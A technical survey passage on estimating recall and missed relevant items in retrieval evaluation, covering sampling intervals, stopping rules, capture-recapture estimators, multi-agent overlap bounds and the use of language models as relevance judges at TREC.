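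Webber used simulation to compare nine methods of calculating confidence intervals for recall. A 95% interval should contain the true recall for 95% of the samples an evaluator might draw. For large collections with few relevant documents, modelled on the legal track, the normal interval contained it 86% of the time on average, and much less often in some cases. A common fix is to add imaginary relevant and irrelevant items to each sample before calculating the interval. Adding one of each raised the average to 90%, but adding two of each lowered it to 83%.

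The method Webber recommends reached 95% and was reliable in every setting tested:

1. For the retrieved and the unretrieved items separately, start with a vague probability distribution over how many are relevant. Webber uses the beta-binomial distribution with both of its parameters set to 0.5.
2. Update each distribution with the labels from that part's sample.
3. Draw a random total from each distribution and calculate the recall that the pair implies. Repeat this 40,000 times.
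4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

For the team with the 107%, this gave an interval from 45% to 93%. Webber also advises using about a fifth of the judgments on the retrieved items and the rest on the unretrieved ones, although this makes the estimate of precision less certain.

Webber's intervals are designed to have the right coverage on average, so their coverage may be too low in a particular collection. A party that needs a guarantee can use the exact bounds from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, which combine the lowest plausible number of relevant items retrieved with the highest plausible number missed. The resulting bound on recall is valid for any collection, but it is more cautious.

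### Sampling some items more heavily

A simple random sample spends most of its judgments on plainly irrelevant items. Evaluators can give promising items a better chance of selection, as long as they know each item's chance and correct for it. The standard correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

estimated R = the sum, over the relevant items in the sample, of 1 / chance of selection

A relevant item with a one-in-50 chance counts as 50, because it stands for all the similar items that the sample passed over.

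The easiest way to do this is to divide the ranking into bands, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. In the over-sampling example, the 2,200 most promising items outside the pool contained 220 relevant ones, and the other 97,000 contained 380. If the evaluator reads 300 items from the first group and 1,700 from the second, the first sample should contain about 30 relevant items, each counting as 7.3 relevant items in the estimate, and the second about seven, each counting as 57. The standard error of the estimated number of missed relevant items is about 150, compared with 170 for a simple random sample of 2,000.

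The gain is small because most of the missed items are spread thinly through the lower stratum. Reading 1,000 items from each stratum would give a standard error of about 190, which is worse than simple sampling, because too few judgments would go to the lower stratum, where most of the uncertainty is. Stratifying helps much only if the ranking has put most of the missed items near the top.

The legal track grouped documents into strata by which teams had returned them, so n teams gave up to 2ⁿ strata. The organizers sampled only sparsely from the stratum that no team had returned, which makes Webber's intervals wide. For one topic, the merged results of many automatic runs had an estimated recall of 35%, with an interval from 19% to 58%.

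*Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* proposes a method that adjusts each document's chance of selection as judging goes on. Like a bandit, it favours runs that have done well so far and documents near the top of each run. But every document in the pool keeps a known chance of selection, so the final weights can correct for the bias that distorted NIST's greedy bandit.

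Samples can also estimate measures that depend on rank. Average precision is the expected score when you pick a relevant item at random, pick a second item at random from those at or above its rank, and score 1 if the second item is relevant. A relevant item that the system missed scores 0. Yilmaz and Aslam's inferred average precision estimates this expected score from a partly judged ranking. Suppose the sample includes a relevant item at rank 10 and four of the nine items above it, and three of those four are relevant. The second pick has a 1/10 chance of being the rank-10 item itself and a 9/10 chance of being an item above it, which has an estimated 3/4 chance of being relevant. The estimated precision at rank 10 is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.775. The estimate for the whole ranking is the average of these values over the relevant items.

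These corrections work only for items that could have entered the sample. *Active Sampling* draws from the pool, so an item that every run ranked below the pool depth cannot be selected, and weighting cannot correct for its absence. The estimates are therefore only as fair to a new system as the pool is. If all the runs rely on title words, the sample reproduces their bias with fewer judgments.

Giving every item some chance of being sampled removes the bias on average over many samples, but the evaluator has only one sample, and a shared blind spot can still make its estimate far off. Suppose the evaluator of the invented collection trusts the ranking and reads 1,800 of the 2,200 promising items but only 200 of the other 97,000. There is a 46% chance that the 200 contain nothing relevant, and then R appears to be about 620 and A's recall about 48%. If they contain one relevant item, it counts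 as 485, and A's recall appears to be 27%.

### Adding up a classifier's probabilities

Yang and colleagues' sum of predicted probabilities needs no random sample. Their formula is

estimated recall = sum of the probabilities of the reviewed documents / sum of the probabilities of all documents

The reviewers know how many relevant documents they have found, but the formula uses the classifier's estimate for those too, so the error cancels if the classifier's probabilities are all too high by the same factor. Yang and colleagues found that this version worked substantially better.

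The method assumes that the classifier is calibrated, so that, for example, one in ten of the documents it gives a 10% probability is relevant. In simulations, the sum of the probabilities was usually too high for easy topics, so reviews continued longer than necessary, and too low for hard ones, so reviews stopped too early.

A classifier's calibration matters most on the unread items, where it is hardest to check. If a classifier gives each of the 97,000 unread items in the invented collection a 0.4% probability of being relevant, it predicts 388 relevant items, which is about right. At 0.1%, it predicts 97. Finding out which estimate is closer requires labeling a random sample of the unread items, which the method was meant to avoid.

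Yang and colleagues also calculate an interval and stop only when its lower end reaches the target. For a 90% target, this reduced the typical error in recall from 22 points to 14. But the calculation assumes that the probabilities are correct and accounts only for random variation, so a badly calibrated classifier can produce a narrow interval that misses the true recall.

### Stopping rules with a guarantee

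Bron and colleagues distinguish heuristic stopping rules, such as the knee rule, from certified ones, which come with a formal statistical statement about recall. AutoStop, a certified rule, samples documents at random, with higher probability near the top of the ranking, and estimates R with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Its cautious version stops when the recall target would be met even if R were at the upper end of its interval. AutoStop needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and memory use grows with the square of the collection size.

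Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule directly tests whether recall is still below the target. Suppose the reviewers have read 3,000 items, found 620 relevant ones and want 95% recall. If recall were still below 95%, at least 33 relevant items would be left among the 97,000 unread. The reviewers read unread items in random order, and the program keeps recalculating the probability of finding so few relevant ones if recall were still below 95%. They stop when that probability falls below 5%.

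If none of the sampled items were relevant, this would take about 8,400 more judgments. The invented collection has 380 relevant items left, so the reviewers would find about 33 of them in that sample and rightly continue. They would do better to improve the search, which the rule does not do, because reaching 95% recall by random reading would take about 84,000 judgments.

To save work, one version of the rule skips the random reading and treats the latest batches from the classifier as if they were random. These batches normally contain more relevant documents than a random sample would, so the rule tends to stop late. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, it reached an average recall of 76% when the target was 10%, and for a 90% target it took 17 times as much review work as stopping at the ideal point. It can still stop too early when the classifier consistently misses some kinds of relevant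 documents.

Certified rules also restrict how reviewers may use the sample. Checking one sample repeatedly introduces the bias that Lewis and colleagues analysed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require reviewers to fix the search and the audit rule before seeing any audit labels. If the audit fails and the reviewers use the missed documents to improve the search, they need a fresh sample to certify the new version. Even if they learn only that the first search failed, they have gained information from the old sample.

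Some recent work abandons the recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, study medical reviews that ask whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough, such as whether it detects more than 75% of cases. Their program updates the estimate of the test's accuracy after each relevant study and stops once the 95% interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Across 135 review questions, the answer at that point matched the answer from all the available studies in 93% of cases for the share of illnesses detected and 97% for the rate of false alarms. Reviewers would have skipped 74% and 85% of the documents, respectively, with recall of only 42% and 31%.

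For comparison, Fletcher and Stevenson ran a rule that draws random documents until it has three relevant ones, then stops the review once it has found all three again. The rule agreed with the full evidence almost every time and reached 99.9% recall, but it saved only 49% of the reading. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) goes further by weighing the cost of more reading against its likely effect on the final decision.

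This tradeoff is sensible when the question can be answered with one number and an error in about one case out of 14 is acceptable. It does not help a lawyer who must hand over every relevant document, because the program stops without estimating how many of them are still unread.

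## Estimating missed items from the overlap between searchers

Capture-recapture estimates how many relevant items remain unfound by comparing the relevant items that two or more searches have already found. A small overlap suggests that many others remain. This method needs no extra judgments, whereas random samples of the unread items give trustworthy estimates of recall but require thousands of extra judgments when relevant items are rare.

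Biologists use the method to count animals. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes a pond with 18 fish. A biologist catches seven, marks them and returns them. The next day, 40% of the fish caught are marked. If the second catch is typical of the pond, the seven marked fish are about 40% of the total, so the pond holds about 7 / 0.4, or 17.5 fish. The Danish marine biologist C. G. J. Petersen used this calculation for plaice in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln described it again in 1930, so statisticians call it the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

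Two searches can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one finds n1 relevant items, the other finds n2, and m items appear in both. If the searches are independent, the share of the second search's finds that the first also found, m / n2, should be close to the first search's recall, n1 / R. Solving for R gives

estimated R = n1 × n2 / m

For A and B, the estimate is 300 × 240 / 140, or about 514, but the true number is 1,000. A found 58% of B's relevant items, and the formula uses that figure as A's recall. A's actual recall is 30%. If the searches were independent, they would share only about 72 items. They share 140 because both find the same easy ones. The usual 95% interval, 474 to 553, excludes the true number because it allows only for chance variation in the overlap.

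### What the formula assumes

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four assumptions: the searches are independent, every item is equally easy to find, nobody mistakes one item for another, and the set does not change between searches.

Independence fails when appearing on one list changes an item's chance of appearing on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes an example in which the hospital doctors who code a patient's diagnosis often also report the case to other registers, so the lists overlap more than independent ones would. This positive dependence makes the estimated total too low. Negative dependence, where items on one list are less likely to be on the other, makes it too high.

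When some items are easier to find than others, the searchers' results are positively dependent even if the searchers never communicate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 relevant items are easy, and each of two searchers finds 90% of these but only 10% of the other 800. Each finds 260 items, and they share about 170, so the estimate is 260 × 260 / 170, or 398, instead of 1,000. The problem disappears if just one of the searches is equally likely to find every relevant item, as a random sample is. If one searcher finds 300 of the 1,000 relevant items, and a random sample of the collection contains 50 relevant items, 15 of which that searcher also found, the estimate is 300 × 50 / 15, or 1,000. Random sampling is therefore a special case of capture-recapture in which the assumptions hold by design.

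Matching errors change the overlap. If A and B return differently formatted copies of 20 shared items and nobody matches them, m falls to 120 and the estimate rises to 600. If someone wrongly matches 20 pairs of different items, m rises to 160 and the estimate falls to 450. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) notes that the matching must usually be perfect for the estimate to be unbiased.

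Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, show how much the matching rule can affect the estimate. They compared the 5,316 causes and effects in Wikidata with the 12,741 in ConceptNet, another collection of general knowledge. Only 208 descriptions matched word for word, which implies a total of about 326,000 causes and effects. When they also merged descriptions with nearly the same meaning, the estimate fell to about 294,000, of which the two collections together covered 5.8%. The overlap in links between causes and effects was so small that the estimated number of links was 10.2 million, give or take 9 million. Berenberg and Bagrow doubt that the two collections are independent.

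The overlap also shrinks when the set of relevant items changes between searches. Suppose a fifth of the relevant web pages disappear between A's search and B's, and the same number of new ones appear. B still finds 240 pages, but A had found only 112 of them, so the estimate rises from 514 to 643. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study of Cambodia, notes that even the few children who moved in or out during its two-day count would have inflated its estimate.

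### Items that should not have been counted

The formula also requires every counted item to be relevant. If a judge wrongly accepts 60 of A's irrelevant items, none of which B returned, n1 rises to 360 while m stays at 140, and the estimate rises to 617. Ecologists have the same problem when an error in reading an animal's DNA creates a record of a nonexistent animal, a "ghost" that can't be recaptured.

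Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a huge body of code in the proof language Lean. For 1,000 files, the compiled code gave a complete list of 74,660 cases in which a file used a definition or theorem from another file. A simple text search proposed 14,704 cases, of which 12,025 were real, a precision of 82%. Treating the two lists as two searches gives

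74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025 ≈ 91,300

or 1.22 times the truth. Because one list is complete, the ratio has to equal 1 divided by the precision of the other. The text search's recall was only 16%, but recall cancels out of the formula. The 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, so a large overlap made the wrong answer look very precise.

Items wrongly marked as relevant push the estimate up, and items that are easy for all searchers to find push it down, so the two errors can cancel and produce a plausible total by chance. Takamatsu and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the matches and reporting their precision alongside the estimate.

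### Chao's estimator and the Good-Turing idea

With several searchers, an evaluator can count how many of them found each item. Let D be the number of relevant items found at all, f1 the number that exactly one searcher found, and f2 the number that exactly two found. The statistician Anne Chao proposed this estimator in 1987:

estimated R = D + f1² / (2 × f2)

If no item was found by exactly two searchers (f2 = 0), the fraction is replaced by f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2, where f1 is the number of items found by exactly one searcher. When most of the items found were found by only one searcher, the searchers probably missed many others.

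The formula comes from the Poisson distribution. If searchers find an item λ times on average, the chances that they find it zero, one or two times are e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ / 2. When λ is the same for every item, the expected number of missed items is exactly f1² / (2 × f2), with f1 and f2 at their expected values. When some items are harder to find than others, λ varies, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number missed is at least that large, so Chao's estimator is a lower bound.

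The Poisson distribution allows any number of finds per item, but k searchers can find an item at most k times. If all items are equally findable, the estimate of missed items is therefore too high by a factor of k / (k − 1), which is 2 for two searchers and 1.25 for five. For A and B, f1 is 260 and f2 is 140, so the formula gives 241 missed items and a total of 641. This total is closer to 1,000 than 514 is, but only because the overestimate partly offsets another error.

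The Good-Turing idea starts from the chance that the next find will be new. If searchers have made n finds in all, counting repeats, that chance is about f1 / n. When all items are equally findable, the items found so far are a share 1 − f1 / n of the total, so

estimated R = D / (1 − f1 / n)

If every find is a different item, the estimate is infinite, and if every item has been found at least twice, it equals D. For A and B, n is 540 and the estimate is 400 / 0.519, or 771. The formula assumes that a searcher can find the same item more than once, which A and B cannot do, so single finds are too common and raise the estimate.

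The same counts give 514, 641 or 771, depending on the assumption. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain that models that fit the observed counts equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, and that the data cannot show which is right. They advise against publishing any estimate unless the analyst can justify the assumption behind it.

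### Deciding when a literature review may stop

Bron and colleagues use Chao's estimator to decide when reviewers can stop reading. A review normally has one program choosing the documents, so they replace it with five that search separately:

1. Four classifiers of different kinds rank the documents, and a fifth program picks at random. Each starts with its own relevant and irrelevant example and learns only from documents it has proposed.
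2. The system picks one of the five at random, and the reviewer labels the next document that program proposes.
3. If another program has already proposed the document, the system reuses the label, records a second find and picks again.
4. The system calculates Chao's estimate and its 95% interval from the five lists.
5. The review stops when the number of relevant documents found, divided by the estimated total, reaches the target. A cautious version divides by the upper end of the interval.

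In one example, 120 of 2,481 documents are relevant. After 500 decisions, the programs had found 92 of them: 40 by only one program, 33 by two, 17 by three and 2 by four. The estimated total is 92 + 40² / 66, or about 116, with an interval from 103 to 145.

The simulated reviews covered 94 datasets, mostly medical, with 30 sets of starting examples for each. The table gives the results for a 95% recall target, alongside those for AutoStop, the certified rule based on random sampling, and the budget rule, a relative of the knee rule that has no recall target.

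| Stopping rule | Average recall | Runs with at least 95% recall | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, cautious | 95.9% | 70% | 40% |
| Chao, best estimate | 84% | 10% | 23% |
| AutoStop, cautious | 98.2% | 89% | 74% |
| Budget rule | 97.0% | 76% | 35% |

The cautious rule's average recall equals the user's target, but 30% of runs missed it. If the interval were reliable, its upper end would fall below the true total only about one time in 40. One reason for the misses is that Chao's estimator tends to be too low when some documents are hard to find. Another is that the program checked the estimate after every ten decisions and stopped the first time it was good enough, which can cause the bias that Lewis and colleagues analysed.

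The four classifiers also represent documents by the same word counts, so they are likely to miss the same ones. The program that picks at random gives every document a chance of being found, but it takes up about a fifth of the reading. Even with perfect stopping, reviewers using the five programs had to read 33% of the documents to reach 95% recall, compared with 22% using AutoTAR. The budget rule met the target more often and with less reading, but Bron and colleagues' method has the advantage that it also estimates how many relevant documents are still missing.

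### How complete is a knowledge base?

A knowledge base stores facts about people, places and things, and its users often want to know whether a list in it is complete. Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, applied the Good-Turing formula and related ones to Wikidata, which volunteers edit. They treated each month as a search that found every item mentioned in that month's edits, then tested the estimates on eight classes whose true size they took from outside sources. Six of them show how the results varied:

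| Class | In Wikidata | True number | Share present | Gap between Good-Turing estimate and Wikidata count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities of the Czech Republic | 6,256 | 6,258 | almost 100% | 0.02% |
| Paintings by Vincent van Gogh | 848 | 864 | 98% | 0.3% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 90% | 11% |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 84% | 8% |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 68% | 1.6% |
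| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 44% | 33% |

The last column is an average over the final four months. Luggen and colleagues propose it as a test of completeness because it doesn't require knowing the true size. It works for the Czech municipalities and the mountains, but it makes the cathedrals look far more complete than the skyscrapers, although almost a third of the cathedrals are missing. Editors had probably returned to the same 63 cathedrals so often that too few had been found only once to indicate that another 30 were missing.

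Bulk imports cause the opposite error. When somebody adds hundreds of paintings at once, f1 jumps and the estimate is too high. Razniewski and colleagues report the same effect from "streakers", paid contributors who add many entries at once. A common remedy is to cap f1 at two standard deviations above the average. Luggen and colleagues recommend either this capped version or the jackknife, which adds slightly less than f1 to the number of items found. Razniewski and colleagues caution that these experiments are hard to judge because so few classes have a known size.

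### What agreement and acceptance can establish

Chao's estimator already suggests that overlap is better for bounding a total than for estimating it. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, develop this idea for AI agents that pass items to a costly human assessor. An item is relevant if the assessor would accept it, and the assessor sees only items that at least one agent nominated. Chang and Zhang ask what each kind of evidence could establish even with unlimited data.

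Agreement between agents does not show that their verdicts are correct. Agents built on similar models make similar mistakes, so Chang and Zhang assume that all of them judge an item only from a shared representation. If 70% of the items with a given representation are relevant, any verdict on that group is wrong at least 30% of the time, however many agents vote. The agents would produce the same outputs if only 10% were relevant, so no statistic of those outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

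The share of pooled items that the assessor accepts is the pool's precision, but it provides almost no information about recall. The combined recall of A and B could be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%.

### Overlap as a lower bound on missed items

The assessor's judgments are more informative if the evaluator records which searcher found each relevant item. Chang and Zhang replace independence with the weaker assumption of positive dependence, which means that one searcher is at least as likely to find a relevant item that the other found as one that the other missed.

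B found 140 of the 300 relevant items that A found, or 47%. It also found 100 that A missed. If x relevant items escaped both, B's success rate on the items that A missed is 100 / (100 + x). Positive dependence means that this rate is at most 47%, so x must be at least 114. In general,

missed items ≥ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

The right-hand side is 160 × 100 / 140, or about 114. Adding the 400 known items gives 514, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which is now a minimum for R. A's recall is therefore at most 300 / 514, or 58%, and B's is at most 47%. Both limits are correct, since the true values are 30% and 24%, and they are much tighter than the limits of 75% and 60% from the pool alone.

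Positive dependence is plausible when some items are easier to find than others. Chang and Zhang show that it follows if each item has a single level of findability, every agent is at least as likely to find an easier item as a harder one, and the agents are otherwise independent. Overlap cannot provide a lower limit for recall, because items that no agent can find are consistent with positive dependence and do not affect the counts. The lower limit for A stays at 0.3%.

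With three or more agents, the evaluator can leave some out, count only the items those agents did not nominate, and divide the rest into two groups. Each way of doing this gives a valid lower bound if positive dependence holds for it, and the largest valid bound is the most informative.

### What one more searcher can add

Chang and Zhang also give an upper bound on what another agent can contribute. If the agents are interchangeable, so that swapping any two would change nothing on average, then agent k + 1 adds an average of at most f1 / k new relevant items, where f1 is the number of relevant items found by exactly one of the first k agents. Any item that agent k + 1 adds was missed by the first k − 1 agents. Agent k + 1 finds as many of the items they missed, on average, as agent k does, and the ones agent k finds make up an average of 1 / k of the f1 items.

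For A and B, the limit is 260 / 2, or 130 items. System C, from outside the pool, added 280. The bound shows when another searcher like A or B is not worth adding, but it does not apply to a new kind of searcher such as C, which searches differently and so is not interchangeable with them.

### An audit, and a conference with 1,000 papers

Chang and Zhang avoid assumptions about the agents by estimating the number of missed items from a random sample of the unread items, which they call an audit. The sample's size depends on the accuracy the evaluator wants, not on the number of agents.

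In their invented example, a conference receives 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers nominate 200, and human experts accept 120 of these. The experts have not read the other 800, so recall is between 120 / 920, or 13%, and 100%. Each reviewer is the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair shares 6 that the third reviewer misses, and all three nominate 12. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 does not nominate, reviewers 1 and 2 find 30 each alone and 6 together. The three reviewers therefore miss at least 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, acceptable papers, and recall is at most 120 / 270, or 44%. Comparing reviewer 1 with the other two combined gives a weaker lower bound of 30 × 66 / 24, or about 83 missed papers.

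The conference can pay for 200 more expert reviews. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 90 / 3, or 30, acceptable papers. Auditing 192 of the 800 unread papers would estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence, and should find at least 36 acceptable papers. If it found exactly 36, the estimate would be 150 missed papers, and the audit alone would give a recall range of 38% to 55%. The overlap bound lowers the upper end to 44%. The audit finds more papers and gives firmer evidence, but it uses nearly the whole budget, while a fourth reviewer requires expert reviews only for its new nominations.

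The audit takes little work here because so many papers are acceptable. In the invented collection, the same margin of five percentage points would be 5,000 items, far more than the 600 that are missing.

### When searchers specialise

Positive dependence can fail when searchers cover different parts of a collection. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 relevant items are emails and 500 are contracts. One searcher finds 400 emails and 50 contracts, and the other finds 50 emails and 400 contracts. If they are independent within each type, they share 80 items and together find 820, so they miss 180. The bound gives 370 × 370 / 80, or 1,711 missed items, which is nearly ten times the true number. Chang and Zhang advise applying the bound within each specialism. For the emails alone, it gives 360 × 10 / 40, or 90 missed items, and the contracts give another 90, for the correct total of 180.

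*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* covers breast cancer patients listed by a screening programme, medical team meetings and a registry of tissue diagnoses. Comparing the screening and meeting lists gave an estimated total of 958 patients, while comparing each of them with the registry gave 766 and 814. Among patients in the registry, the odds of being on the meeting list were about half as high for those on the screening list as for those not on it. Pooling the screening and meeting lists and comparing the result with the registry gave 803.

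The third list revealed the problem. With only two lists, the evaluator has to rely on knowing how the searchers work or audit a random sample of the unread items. For the emails and contracts, such a sample would point to about 180 missed items, far below the supposed minimum of 1,711, which would show that the assumption was wrong.

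## Language models as relevance judges

Estimating the number of missed items precisely can take tens of thousands of judgments, and human judging is slow. A typical TREC track occupies about six contractors for two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). A language model is much cheaper. In *It Takes Two to Probe* (2026), a study of search across images and text, OpenAI's o3 labelled 6,554 query-candidate pairs for about $6. At that price, labelling the 99,200 items that neither A nor B returned would cost about $90 and extend the judged set from 800 items to the whole collection.

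Whether the labels are accurate enough depends on their use. A comparison of systems can still be reliable despite many labeling errors, but when relevant items are rare, wrongly accepting even a few items per hundred can greatly inflate a count of the relevant set.

### How a model grades a passage

Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside human labellers since late 2022. Microsoft did not release its software, so a team led from the University of Waterloo built an open-source version that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) describe in *UMBRELA*. It works in four steps:

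1. The tool fills a prompt with the query, one passage and the definitions of four grades. Grade 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 that it seems related but does not answer it, 2 that it contains some answer, perhaps an unclear one, and 3 that it is entirely about the query and contains the exact answer.
2. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, rate how well the passage matches that, rate how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh the two.
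3. The model returns a single grade without an explanation.
4. For measures that need a yes or a no, the evaluator counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

GPT-4o regraded the passages that NIST's judges had labelled for the deep learning tracks of 2019 to 2023. It matched the human grade for about 75% of the passages that people had graded 0, but for only about 50%, 30% and 45% of those graded 1, 2 and 3. With the grades reduced to relevant or not, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.42 and 0.50. The rankings of systems by nDCG@10 under the two sets of grades agreed much better, with a tau between 0.87 and 0.94.

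The human labels from those tracks were already public, so the model might have seen some of them in training. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, reduced this risk at TREC 2024 by using queries that the organizers had collected from Bing shortly before the deadline. UMBRELA graded the pooled top 20 of 77 runs for all 301 queries, about 108,000 passages. NIST's judges read the full pool for 27 queries, about 9,000 passages. On those 27, the two sets of labels ranked the runs as follows:

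| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over queries | Tau, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The team concludes that UMBRELA's labels can replace human labels for scoring whole runs. The recall in the last row is relative recall, because both the model and the human assessors labelled only the pool.

The 2025 track posed longer questions with several parts and graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts they covered. Its organizers combined the labels of several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) list a majority vote over variants of UMBRELA among the entries. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that on the 22 questions that people judged, the models again ranked whole runs much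 as people did but agreed with people less on single questions. Participants could also submit their own relevance labels, which the organizers compared with the human grades.

Replacing human judges with a language model can change how systems rank by recall. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites studies of Portuguese collections in which model labels reproduced the human ranking for nDCG@10 but not for precision or recall at 10. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) had one model write rules for each relevance grade from labelled examples and a second model apply them. On the 2019 deep learning data, Spearman's correlation between the system rankings from model and human labels was 0.97 for nDCG@10 but 0.76 for mean average precision, which depends more on the number of relevant passages.

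### Filling gaps in human labels

Instead of replacing people, a model can label only what they left unjudged. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, simulated this with the deep learning labels from 2019 to 2021. They deleted up to 90% of the labels of grades 1 to 3 and had a model replace them, after showing it two human-labelled examples of each grade. With 90% deleted, the rankings compared with those from the full labels as follows:

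| Year | Tau, gaps counted as irrelevant | Tau, gaps filled by Vicuña-7B | Tau, gaps filled by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2020 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2021 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Even Vicuña, a small open model, did far better than the usual convention. But a person had judged every passage whose label was deleted to be at least related to the query, while passages left unlabeled in practice are mostly irrelevant. The experiment therefore tests whether a model recognizes relevant passages and gives little evidence of how often it accepts irrelevant ones.

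The order of systems can also look right when their scores are wrong. On the 2023 data, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.263 with the human labels. After 90% of those labels were deleted, it scored 0.272 when GPT-3.5 filled the gaps and 0.155 when Vicuña did.

### TREC-8 judged again by a model

Voorhees had a language model label about 80,000 of the TREC-8 documents that NIST's judges had read in 1999. The overlap between the model and the judges, which is the number of documents both accepted divided by the number at least one accepted, averaged 0.356. Two judges who each accept 100 documents have that overlap if they have about 53 in common. Yet the 129 runs ranked similarly under both sets of labels, with a tau of 0.880 for mean average precision and 0.883 for precision at 10.

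Some manual runs changed rank substantially. One fell 74 places on mean average precision, but this lowers tau by only 0.018 because it reverses just 74 of the 8,256 pairs among the 129 runs. One possible cause is that the model rejected a large share of the many relevant documents that only manual runs had found.

An older experiment shows how labels can penalize the best systems in this way. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues marked random documents from TREC pools as relevant and used these labels to rank the systems. The best systems ranked among the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random labels had rewarded systems for returning the same documents as many others, whereas the best systems succeed partly by finding documents that others miss.

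### Whose relevant set?

Human judges do not agree with one another much better than this overlap of 0.356. Parry and colleagues list three older studies in which the overlap between human judges was 0.30, 0.36 and 0.49. The 0.36 comes from Voorhees, who collected three people's judgments for each of 48 TREC-4 topics and found a tau of 0.890 between the resulting rankings, almost the same as the model's 0.880 on TREC-8. When Parry and colleagues relabelled the 2019 deep learning passages, the overlap was only 0.15. The queries had no description of what the searcher wanted, and the judges chose from four grades.

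Some disagreements between a model and a human judge are human mistakes. For a query about high cancer rates on "the east coast", a NIST judge gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent, and UMBRELA rejected it. Other disagreements depend on how much inference a judge allows. For a query about the Roman general Marius, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage of quiz clues that describes him without naming him, and the NIST judge rejected it. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second human judge at TREC 2024, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement would also occur between two people.

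The relevant set therefore depends on the judge. Suppose a second person labels the invented collection and also accepts 1,000 items, 530 of them the same as the first person's, an overlap of 0.36. A's recall then has at least four values:

| An item is relevant if it satisfies | R | Found by A | Recall of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first person | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| the second person | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
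| both people | 530 | 200 | 38% |
| either person | 1,470 | 360 | 24% |

Each figure is correct by its own standard. A clearer statement of what the searcher wants narrows the range, and *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that this helps models too.

### When the judge resembles the searcher

Soboroff's main objection to model judges is that judging and searching are the same task, because both predict which items are relevant. If a model judged well enough, it could be the search system. A model that is too slow to read a whole collection for every search can still do so once for a test, although Soboroff expects engineering to solve the speed problem. A model used as a judge also sets a ceiling on measured performance, since a better system gets no credit for relevant items that the model rejects. Soboroff acknowledges that human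 labels impose a ceiling as well. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, answer that only people can supply the standard because search systems exist to serve them.

Clarke's team demonstrated the danger at TREC 2024 by pooling the top 20 results of 15 preliminary runs, having GPT-4o judge them, and ordering its submission mainly by those judgments. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every participant using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. Tau between the two rankings of systems was 0.44 among the top 20 and −0.40 among the top five, where the rankings disagreed on more pairs of systems than they agreed on. The reordering also improved the systems'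 scores under human labels, so honest developers have good reason to adopt it.

They also found that in the original results, tau fell from 0.89 for all systems to 0.51 for the top 20. This is weaker evidence, because the best systems have similar scores and only 27 queries had full human labels. Rankings of those systems based on two different people's labels might differ almost as much.

A judge can favor systems related to it even when no one has copied the judge. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested judges built from re-rankers, which are programs that reorder the initial results of a search. The judges rated the re-rankers they were built from highest, then others in the same family, then the rest.

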